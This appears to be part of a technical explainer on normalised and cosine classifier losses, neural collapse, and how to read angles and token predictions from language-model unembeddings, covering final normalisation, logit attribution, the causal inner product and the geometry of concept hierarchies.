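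| Loss | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, unbalanced | CIFAR-100, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Fixed simplex | 72.1% | 75.4% | 71.3% | 36.2% |
| NormFace | 72.4% | 76.4% | 74.3% | 35.9% |
| NTCE | 72.9% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 39.0% |
| NONL | 73.6% | 76.5% | 76.3% | 40.0% |

The gains on balanced data are modest but probably real. Over five runs on CIFAR-100, NONL's lead over cross-entropy was about four standard deviations. But the comparison slightly favours the normalised losses, because on CIFAR each used the best of 11 scales, chosen by the same validation accuracy that the table reports.

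The gains are larger on unbalanced data. Neither normalisation nor equal spacing can explain the improvement on unbalanced CIFAR-100, because both NormFace and the fixed simplex did worse than cross-entropy there. The comparison with the whole batch seems to matter more, but it works best with large batches. On ImageNet with 2,048 images per batch, NONL reached only 75.0%, below cross-entropy.

On CIFAR-100, the three normalised losses that train their weights reached cross-entropy's final values on four of five collapse measures in under 7.5% of the iterations. The fifth measures how evenly the class weight vectors spread over the available dimensions. On that measure, NONL took 35% of the iterations and the other two took 66% to 74%.

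One can also skip training the final layer and set each class weight vector to the mean direction of its class's training data. Koromilas and colleagues did this for networks trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes other examples away. The usual next step is to train a linear classifier on the finished features, which took about three hours on eight GPUs for ImageNet. Using the class means instead gave the same accuracy on three datasets and was two points more accurate on the fourth.

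### Weak gradients and the choice of scale

Cosine losses also have a weakness that follows from their formula. The gradient of the cosine between h and w_c with respect to h is

(w_c/|w_c| − cos θ_c × h/|h|) / |h|,

and its length is sin θ_c/|h|. Long vectors therefore get weak gradients. For h = (1, 1) and w_1 = (3, 0), the gradient has length 0.5. Doubling h halves the gradient, and a step of a given size also turns a vector of twice the length only half as far. A gradient step therefore turns it a quarter as much.

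The same applies to the class weight vectors, which training moves directly. The gradient is perpendicular to the vector, so each plain gradient step makes the vector slightly longer, and later steps turn it less. Weight decay counteracts this. Deng and colleagues end the layers that produce the features with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's output and so should limit the features' lengths. MagFace keeps feature lengths between 10 and 110.

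The factor sin θ_c is also zero at 0° and 180°, so a feature vector that points directly away from its class gets no pull towards it. With ArcFace the factor becomes sin(θ + m), which reaches zero at about 151° and changes sign beyond that, pushing h away from its class. This should rarely matter, because the angles are around 90° when training begins.

Koromilas and colleagues' theorem holds for every positive scale s, but the scale strongly affects what a network learns in a limited time. For one of the normalised losses, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 71.7% at s = 10, 64.0% at s = 2.5 and 28.2% at s = 1. This is probably because a small scale makes softmax nearly flat. At s = 1, the most similar wrong class can get at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of the least similar one, so the loss can't concentrate on the most similar wrong classes. Koromilas and colleagues recommend scales of 5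 to 10 for small and medium numbers of classes and 10 to 14 for larger ones.

The scale also limits how high the probabilities can go. Markou and colleagues used a scale of 5, at which even a perfect simplex of 1,000 classes gives the right class a probability of only about 13%. Their ImageNet network can still rank the classes correctly, but its probabilities are not a reliable measure of confidence.

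### Equal spacing for unequal classes

A simplex layer puts every pair of class vectors at the same angle, but the features can still represent which classes are similar. For example, the feature vector h for a photograph of a wolf-like husky can lie between the husky and wolf vectors, with high logits for both classes and a low one for buses.

It is less clear whether equal spacing harms the features. Koromilas and colleagues reused their ImageNet networks on eight other datasets by training a new final layer for each. The fixed-simplex network averaged 54.6%, compared with 67.0% for cross-entropy, and on car models it scored 9.8%, compared with 25.9%. But NONL, which also brings the classes close to a simplex, had the best average, 70.7%, so equal spacing alone can't explain the fixed simplex's poor transfer. The loss used with it may be responsible. These tests don't cover training on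 broad classes and then distinguishing their subclasses, where collapse seems most harmful.

Margin losses don't force equal spacing when there are many classes. With 10,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of each would be about 80° away on average. The average was 72° in Deng and colleagues' ArcFace network, so some people's weight vectors were closer together than random directions would be. Those angles may still reflect which faces look alike.

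### Which ambiguities remain

Keeping all vectors at length 1 during training stops common shifts and most unequal stretches from changing the angles, as explained in "Removing what is arbitrary before measuring an angle". A fixed s also prevents lengths from moving between h and W.

A component of h in the unseen subspace, perpendicular to every class weight vector, has no effect on the output of an ordinary classifier. In a cosine classifier, it makes h longer before normalisation, which brings the cosines between h and the class weight vectors closer to zero. The ranking of the classes stays the same but the confidence drops, so removing such components from correctly classified examples lowers the training loss. The component's direction within the unseen subspace still has no effect on the output.

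The lengths of h and w_c before normalisation are now arbitrary too, unless the loss uses them, as MagFace's does. Normalisation also doesn't guarantee that w_c points towards the data of class c, as the 44° angle in the face network shows. Nor does it guarantee that a class would have the same neighbours after another training run.

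## Applying the reading to language models

A language model predicts the next token, and its last step is the same kind of classifier as before, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a much-studied model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a feature vector h of 768 numbers. Each token has a row in W, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the dot product of that row with h.

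With 65 times as many classes as dimensions, the unembeddings can't form a regular simplex, and the best arrangements for so many classes (softmax codes) are mostly unknown. The decision vectors usually span every dimension that h can use, so there is rarely an unseen subspace. Language models also normalise h just before the output, some tokens are millions of times as common as others, and many models use the same vectors to read and predict tokens, all of which affect the angles.

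### How the final normalisation limits the length of h

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. If x is the final total at one position in the text, the model computes

x̂ = x / √(ε + average of the squared entries of x)

h = γ ⊙ x̂ + β,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the bias β are learned. This is RMSNorm, which many recent models use without β. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which first subtracts from x the average of its entries.

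Apart from the effect of ε, x̂ always has length √d, about 27.7 in GPT-2 small, so it lies on a sphere. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that the gain turns this sphere into an ellipsoid unless all the gain's entries have the same absolute value. The bias then moves the centre away from the origin, as *Traveling Words* (2023) notes. The length of h can therefore vary a little.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) confirmed this in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, using the outputs of four open models. They took the log probabilities and undid the unembedding, the bias and the gain. The results lay several orders of magnitude closer to a sphere when they used the parameters of the model that produced the outputs than when they used another model's.

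Angles are easier to read if we treat x̂ as the feature vector and fold the gain into the weights, so that each unembedding w_t becomes γ ⊙ w_t. The logits stay the same, but the angles change. For example, the unembeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 90° apart. With a gain of (2, 1), they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53° apart. The bias β adds a constant, w_t·β, to each token's logit, like an ordinary class bias.

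An image classifier can become more confident by lengthening h, but x̂ has a fixed length, so a language model has to change the direction of x̂ instead. Suppose x = (3, 4), there is no gain or bias, and the decision vector between two tokens is (1, 0). Normalisation divides x by 3.54, so the lead is 0.85. If the second entry of x were 0, normalisation would divide by only 2.12 and the lead would be 1.41. The second entry has no weight in this decision, but it lowers the confidence by making x longer before the division.

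Some neurons appear to work this way. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) cites research on "entropy neurons", which write into directions that the unembedding barely amplifies and act through the normalisation.

### Why "nearest token" is the wrong picture

People often imagine that h moves through space and the model outputs the token whose unembedding is nearest. Expanding the squared distance shows the error:

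|h − w_t|² = |h|² − 2 w_t·h + |w_t|².

Without biases, the most probable token is the one with the largest w_t·h. The unembedding nearest to h is the one with the largest w_t·h − |w_t|²/2, so it can belong to a different token. In the toy classifier, h = (1, 1) equals w_2, but the classifier still predicts class 1. Adding the same vector to every unembedding can also change which one is nearest to h without changing any prediction.

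*LLM Basics*, an online introduction to this misconception, recommends thinking of tokens as directions that also have a size, which is closer to the truth. But it also states that the direction of the final vector determines the token and its length determines the confidence. In a model with a final normalisation, direction almost entirely determines both the token and the confidence.

### Reading tokens off a vector

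Researchers often want to know which tokens a vector promotes, such as the output of one neuron. A safe procedure is:

1. Fold the gain into the unembeddings. If the model uses LayerNorm, subtract from the vector the average of its entries.
2. Subtract the average unembedding from each unembedding.
3. Decide whether to divide the centred unembeddings by their lengths.
4. Take the dot products with the vector, and compare named tokens by the difference between their results.

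Suppose a vector has a dot product of 5.0 with the unembedding of "cup", 4.8 with that of "glass" and 4.7 with the average unembedding. Centring reduces the first two values to 0.3 and 0.1, so the vector promotes both words only slightly more than the average token. Adding it to x̂ would multiply the odds of "cup" over "glass" by exp(0.2), or about 1.2, with or without centring.

Whether to divide by the unembeddings' lengths in step 3 depends on the question. To predict how the vector changes the logits, we should keep the lengths, because the model uses them. To find the tokens that best describe the vector's direction, it is better to divide by the lengths, or tokens with long unembeddings will fill much of the list. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small's 144 attention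 heads, which move information between positions. They projected every unembedding onto the subspace that a head reads or writes. Without division, the length of the projection had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with the length of the unembedding, or 0.61 after centring. Dividing by length changed these correlations to −0.39 and −0.15 respectively.

Putting a single component's output through the whole normalisation first is a mistake, because this rescales the output to full length and adds β, which makes a negligible contribution look as strong as a complete prediction.

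### A shared direction and uneven lengths

In GPT-2 small, the unembeddings have an average cosine of 0.518 with their own mean, according to Yamagiwa and colleagues. The average for 50,257 independent random vectors would be about 0.004. The shared component therefore makes up roughly a quarter of a typical unembedding's squared length, and it alone would give two unrelated tokens a raw cosine of about 0.27. After centring, the average cosine with the original mean is −0.005. Since the shared component doesn't affect the softmax output, raw cosines between unembeddings are especially misleading in this model.

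Centring should come before dividing by length. Each unembedding's dot product with β is a constant that makes its token more or less likely in every context. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared these products before and after the division. The correlation almost vanished when they divided without centring but stayed strong when they centred first.

The length of a token's vector often varies with its frequency, but not in the same way in every model:

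| Model | How length varies with frequency |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Rare tokens tend to be longer |
| OLMo-1B, output vectors | Length rises up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls |
| OLMo-1B, separate input vectors | Nearly constant |
| A diffusion language model | No trend |

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the OLMo results, which give the lengths early in training, after 10,000 steps. The diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, is from *Lost in Interpolation* (2026). Any rule such as "long means rare" therefore needs checking in each model. In GPT-2, many of the longest vectors belong to "glitch tokens" such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which rarely occur in ordinary text, so training has given them little meaning.

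The vectors of rare tokens also tend to move more late in training. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how far each token's embedding strayed from its average position over the later part of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. A rare token's neighbours may therefore change from one checkpoint to the next.

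### One direction for token frequency

A token's frequency is visible in the direction of its unembedding vector as well as its length. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for a vector q whose dot products with the unembeddings match the logarithms of the token frequencies, up to a constant. They fitted q by least squares, using the most frequent 70% of the vocabulary. The fitted q reproduced the frequencies well in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In untrained models, the fit was hardly better than assuming that all tokens are equally common, so the thousands of adjustable numbers in q don't explain the good fit in trained models.

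They then split h into λq and a part perpendicular to q, with

λ = q·h / |q|².

The log odds of token i over token j are then approximately λ times the logarithm of their frequency ratio, plus a contribution from the perpendicular part. If i is 100 times as common as j, the frequency term multiplies the odds by 100 when λ = 1, multiplies them by 10 when λ = 0.5, and leaves them unchanged when λ = 0.

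Across 200 Wikipedia passages, λ started high and fell as the context grew. It stayed high when the tokens were in random order, and it jumped when one article broke off and another began. So λ seems to track how much the context helps rather than its length. Larger models generally had lower values, and in Llama-3.1-70B λ became slightly negative, which favours rare tokens.

Comparing λ between models is less reliable than Liu, Arora and colleagues suggest, because the split uses the ordinary dot product. Folding the gain into the weights changes λ without changing any prediction, and the perpendicular part of h can also contribute logits that correlate with frequency. The slope of the centred logits against the fitted log frequencies is a safer measure. With M = WᵀΠW from "Removing what is arbitrary before measuring an angle", this slope is qᵀMh/qᵀMq, which stays the same under any invertible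 change of axes.

The intervention doesn't depend on that comparison. Reducing λ while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was running improved its answers to school mathematics problems, but increasing λ or making matched changes in random directions made them worse.

### When input and output share one matrix

A model also needs a vector for each token it reads. In a model with tied weights, such as GPT-2, these input embeddings are the same vectors as the unembeddings. Tying saves many parameters in small models. In Pythia-70M, which doesn't tie its weights, the two matrices contain 73% of all parameters. Larger models, including Llama 3 and the larger Qwen3 models, usually keep the matrices separate.

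Tied vectors mostly reflect their output role. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied OLMo-1B with an untied version, first fitting a linear map between each pair of matrices to allow for different axes. The average cosine between vectors for the same token was 0.719 when the tied vectors were compared with the untied output vectors, and 0.525 when they were compared with the untied input vectors. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but tied GPT-Neo's vectors were also closer to untied Pythia's output vectors (0.637) than to its input vectors (0.507).

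A tied matrix seems to be biased towards its output role because the output layer's gradients are much larger early in training. Scaling up the input gradients reduced this bias. Someone who searches a tied matrix for words with similar meanings will therefore mainly find words that the model predicts in similar places.

Tying also limits the freedom to add the same vector to every row, because doing so to a shared matrix alters every input embedding, even though it leaves the softmax unchanged. To read the output geometry, one should centre a copy of the matrix and leave the original unchanged.

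### Splitting the lead among the model's components

The residual stream is a sum, so the lead of one token over another is also a sum. Direct logit attribution takes each component's contribution c to x, folds in the gain, divides by the actual normalisation scale s (the square root in the formula above), and computes

(w_i − w_j)·(γ ⊙ c) / s.

Together with the constant from β, these terms add up exactly to the lead. The method therefore splits the lead as in "Explaining one decision with a decision vector", but by attention head and neuron rather than by entry of h. Unlike a split by entry, this split doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

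The sum is exact, but it can mislead about causes, partly because s depends on all the components. In the earlier example with x = (3, 4), suppose one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4). Their attributions to the lead are 0.85 and 0, yet removing the second component raises the lead from 0.85 to 1.41.

The method also counts only what a component writes directly to the output. In GPT-2 small, some heads help complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the bar. John bought a drink for" by influencing which name later heads copy. Their direct attribution can be near zero even though the answer depends on them. Backup heads take over when the main name-copying heads stop working, so removing a main head may change the lead by much less than its attribution. Removing or replacing a component and running the rest of the model again measures its total effect, including how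 later components respond.

### Reading predictions from earlier layers

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. In many models, the top tokens get gradually closer to the final prediction from layer to layer.

Applying the final layer's weight vectors to earlier layers assumes that those layers use the same directions, which is often false, as Lopardo and colleagues explain. When the result is a meaningless list of tokens, the information may simply lie along other directions. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a linear map and a bias for each layer that bring its prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

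In their comparison of OLMo models, the tuned lens at the input differed from the final prediction by about 9.2 bits of KL divergence in the tied model and 7.0 in the untied one. The tuned lens is trained on the model's final output, so a good prediction at an early layer shows that the information is present, but not that the model has already used it to choose a token.

### The causal inner product

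Raw angles between unembeddings depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, use concepts to make that choice. They represent a concept such as male versus female by decision vectors between tokens that differ only in that concept, like "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other, as a word's gender and its language can. They then choose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, which they call a causal inner product.

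Their explicit choice is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, counting each token once. This is equivalent to centring the unembeddings and then whitening them, so that they vary equally in all directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as a common shift and an invertible matrix, with the matching change to h, so it leaves the predictions alone. Since C is M/K, it is also the inverse rule from "Removing what is arbitrary before measuring an angle", apart from a constant.

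The rule connects reading a concept with changing it. Suppose a and b are the directions of two separable concepts in unembedding space. Moving the feature vector by C⁻¹a changes the log odds along b by bᵀC⁻¹a. This change is zero if a and b are perpendicular under the causal inner product, so the move changes the first concept without affecting the second.

Whether C is the right matrix is an empirical question. Two concepts are perpendicular under it exactly when their scores, aᵀC⁻¹w_t and bᵀC⁻¹w_t, are uncorrelated over all tokens. This correlation counts every token equally, so a rare fragment of computer code has as much weight as "the". The method also needs concepts that single tokens can express. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that it doesn't naturally cover features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite.

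### Whether hierarchies are perpendicular

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the approach to concepts without opposites, such as "animal". After whitening, they represent each concept as a vector with a length as well as a direction. They predict that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and to the difference between those for "mammal" and "reptile", because changing the kind of animal should not change whether a word refers to an animal. They report that 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, fit this pattern in the language model Gemma.

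They also predict that the members of a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a simplex, which needn't be regular. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so in a space with thousands of dimensions we learn very little from the finding.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same patterns appear where they shouldn't. It repeats the analysis with emotions and finds that words for joy are roughly perpendicular to sadness, though one might expect them to point the opposite way. Categories of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", give similar pictures, as do real animal categories with random, untrained unembeddings.

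To see why, suppose whitening has made all token vectors perpendicular and equally long, and represent a concept by the average of its tokens. With four animals, two of them mammals, the average for "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the average for "mammal" is (½, ½, 0, 0). Their difference is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly perpendicular to the "animal" average. This happens because the mammals are a subset of the animals, regardless of what the words mean. Gemma has many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors perpendicular, but most pairs come close.

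The original team replied by adding controls. The perpendicular pattern remained when they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, which confirms the effect of subsets. When they then estimated the vectors for a concept and its parent from separate sets of words, the pattern disappeared for the shuffled unembeddings but remained for the real ones. They also argued that joy and sadness need not be opposites, since some contexts make both likely.

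Using separate sets answers the strongest part of the objection, though the pictures of simplexes remain uninformative. In the simplified version above, shuffled vectors from separate sets of equal size would give a cosine of about −0.7. The cosine is zero only if new mammal words score as high on the "animal" direction as the words that defined it. This is good evidence that the unembeddings encode the category, but it is a more modest finding than a special geometry for hierarchies.

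*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for the hierarchical structure, deriving it from how often words appear near one another. The directions along which the vectors vary most separate broad categories, and directions with less variation separate finer ones. This holds both in the older word2vec vectors and in language models, and it doesn't require concepts to be exactly perpendicular. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the study of hierarchies to names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which the unembedding method can't handle.

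### Small logit changes that decide the prediction

The causal inner product has a counterpart for feature vectors, hᵀMh, which weights improbable tokens as heavily as probable ones. Xu tested how much this equal weighting matters in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models.

A language model might assign "cup" and "glass" equal probability after "She poured the milk into the". Raising the logit for "cup" slightly and lowering the logit for "glass" by the same amount changes the prediction. The same adjustment to two absurd continuations changes almost nothing, even though the logits move equally far. A better measure than distance between logits weights the squared change in each pair's log odds by the product of the two probabilities.

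Xu sorted the directions of x̂ by how strongly the centred unembedding amplifies them and took the weakest 5%. Replacing a text's component in those directions with an average value moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the prediction and the loss several times as much. The replacement changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47% to 68% of texts, depending on the model.

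This is because a larger share of the difference between probable tokens lies along these weak directions than is typical for the vocabulary as a whole. The weakest 5% of directions contained several times 5% of the squared length of the decision vector between the top two tokens. Much of this excess also appeared for random pairs of frequent tokens, and a smaller part was specific to the context. Compressing the unembedding by dropping its weakest directions therefore raised the loss more than dropping random ones.

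This is a serious limitation for any fixed inner product, including the causal one. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that the natural geometry for such representations is information geometry, which measures distance by the change in predicted probabilities. Those distances depend on the current prediction, so the angle between two directions can change with the context.

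### How far language models collapse

Neural collapse in its original form can't happen in an ordinary language model. There are too many classes for their means to form a simplex, their frequencies are very uneven, and training usually stops long before the model predicts every training token correctly. The next token is also often uncertain. If the same context continues with "cup" in one text and "glass" in another, one feature vector belongs to two classes and can't equal both class means unless the two means coincide.

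Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, looked for weaker forms of collapse. They trained small transformers of many sizes on simple synthetic stories and measured how evenly the class means spread over a sphere, rather than whether they form a simplex. Larger models and those trained for longer tended to be closer to collapse, and models closer to collapse tended to have a lower loss on new text. But larger models trained for longer are better in many ways, so most of this correlation isn't evidence that collapse helps.

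Newer theory starts from the fact that the next token is uncertain. Suppose "cup" follows a context 60% of the time, "glass" 40%, and "bus" never. Minimizing the loss requires the logit for "cup" to be log 1.5, about 0.41, higher than the logit for "glass", but the loss keeps falling as both rise further above the logit for "bus". Xu cites results for free-feature and linear models in which the part of the weights that excludes implausible tokens keeps growing, while the part that sets the odds among plausible ones stays finite.

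The angles can then become almost useless for telling plausible tokens apart. For example, the decision vectors from "bus" to "cup" and "glass" might be (t, 0.2) and (t, −0.2). As t grows from 5 to 50, the angle between them shrinks from 4.6° to 0.5°, while the decision vector between "cup" and "glass" stays at (0, 0.4). Xu found that the weakly amplified directions help separate the plausible tokens, which fits this account, but the measurements don't establish that the strongest directions exclude the implausible ones.
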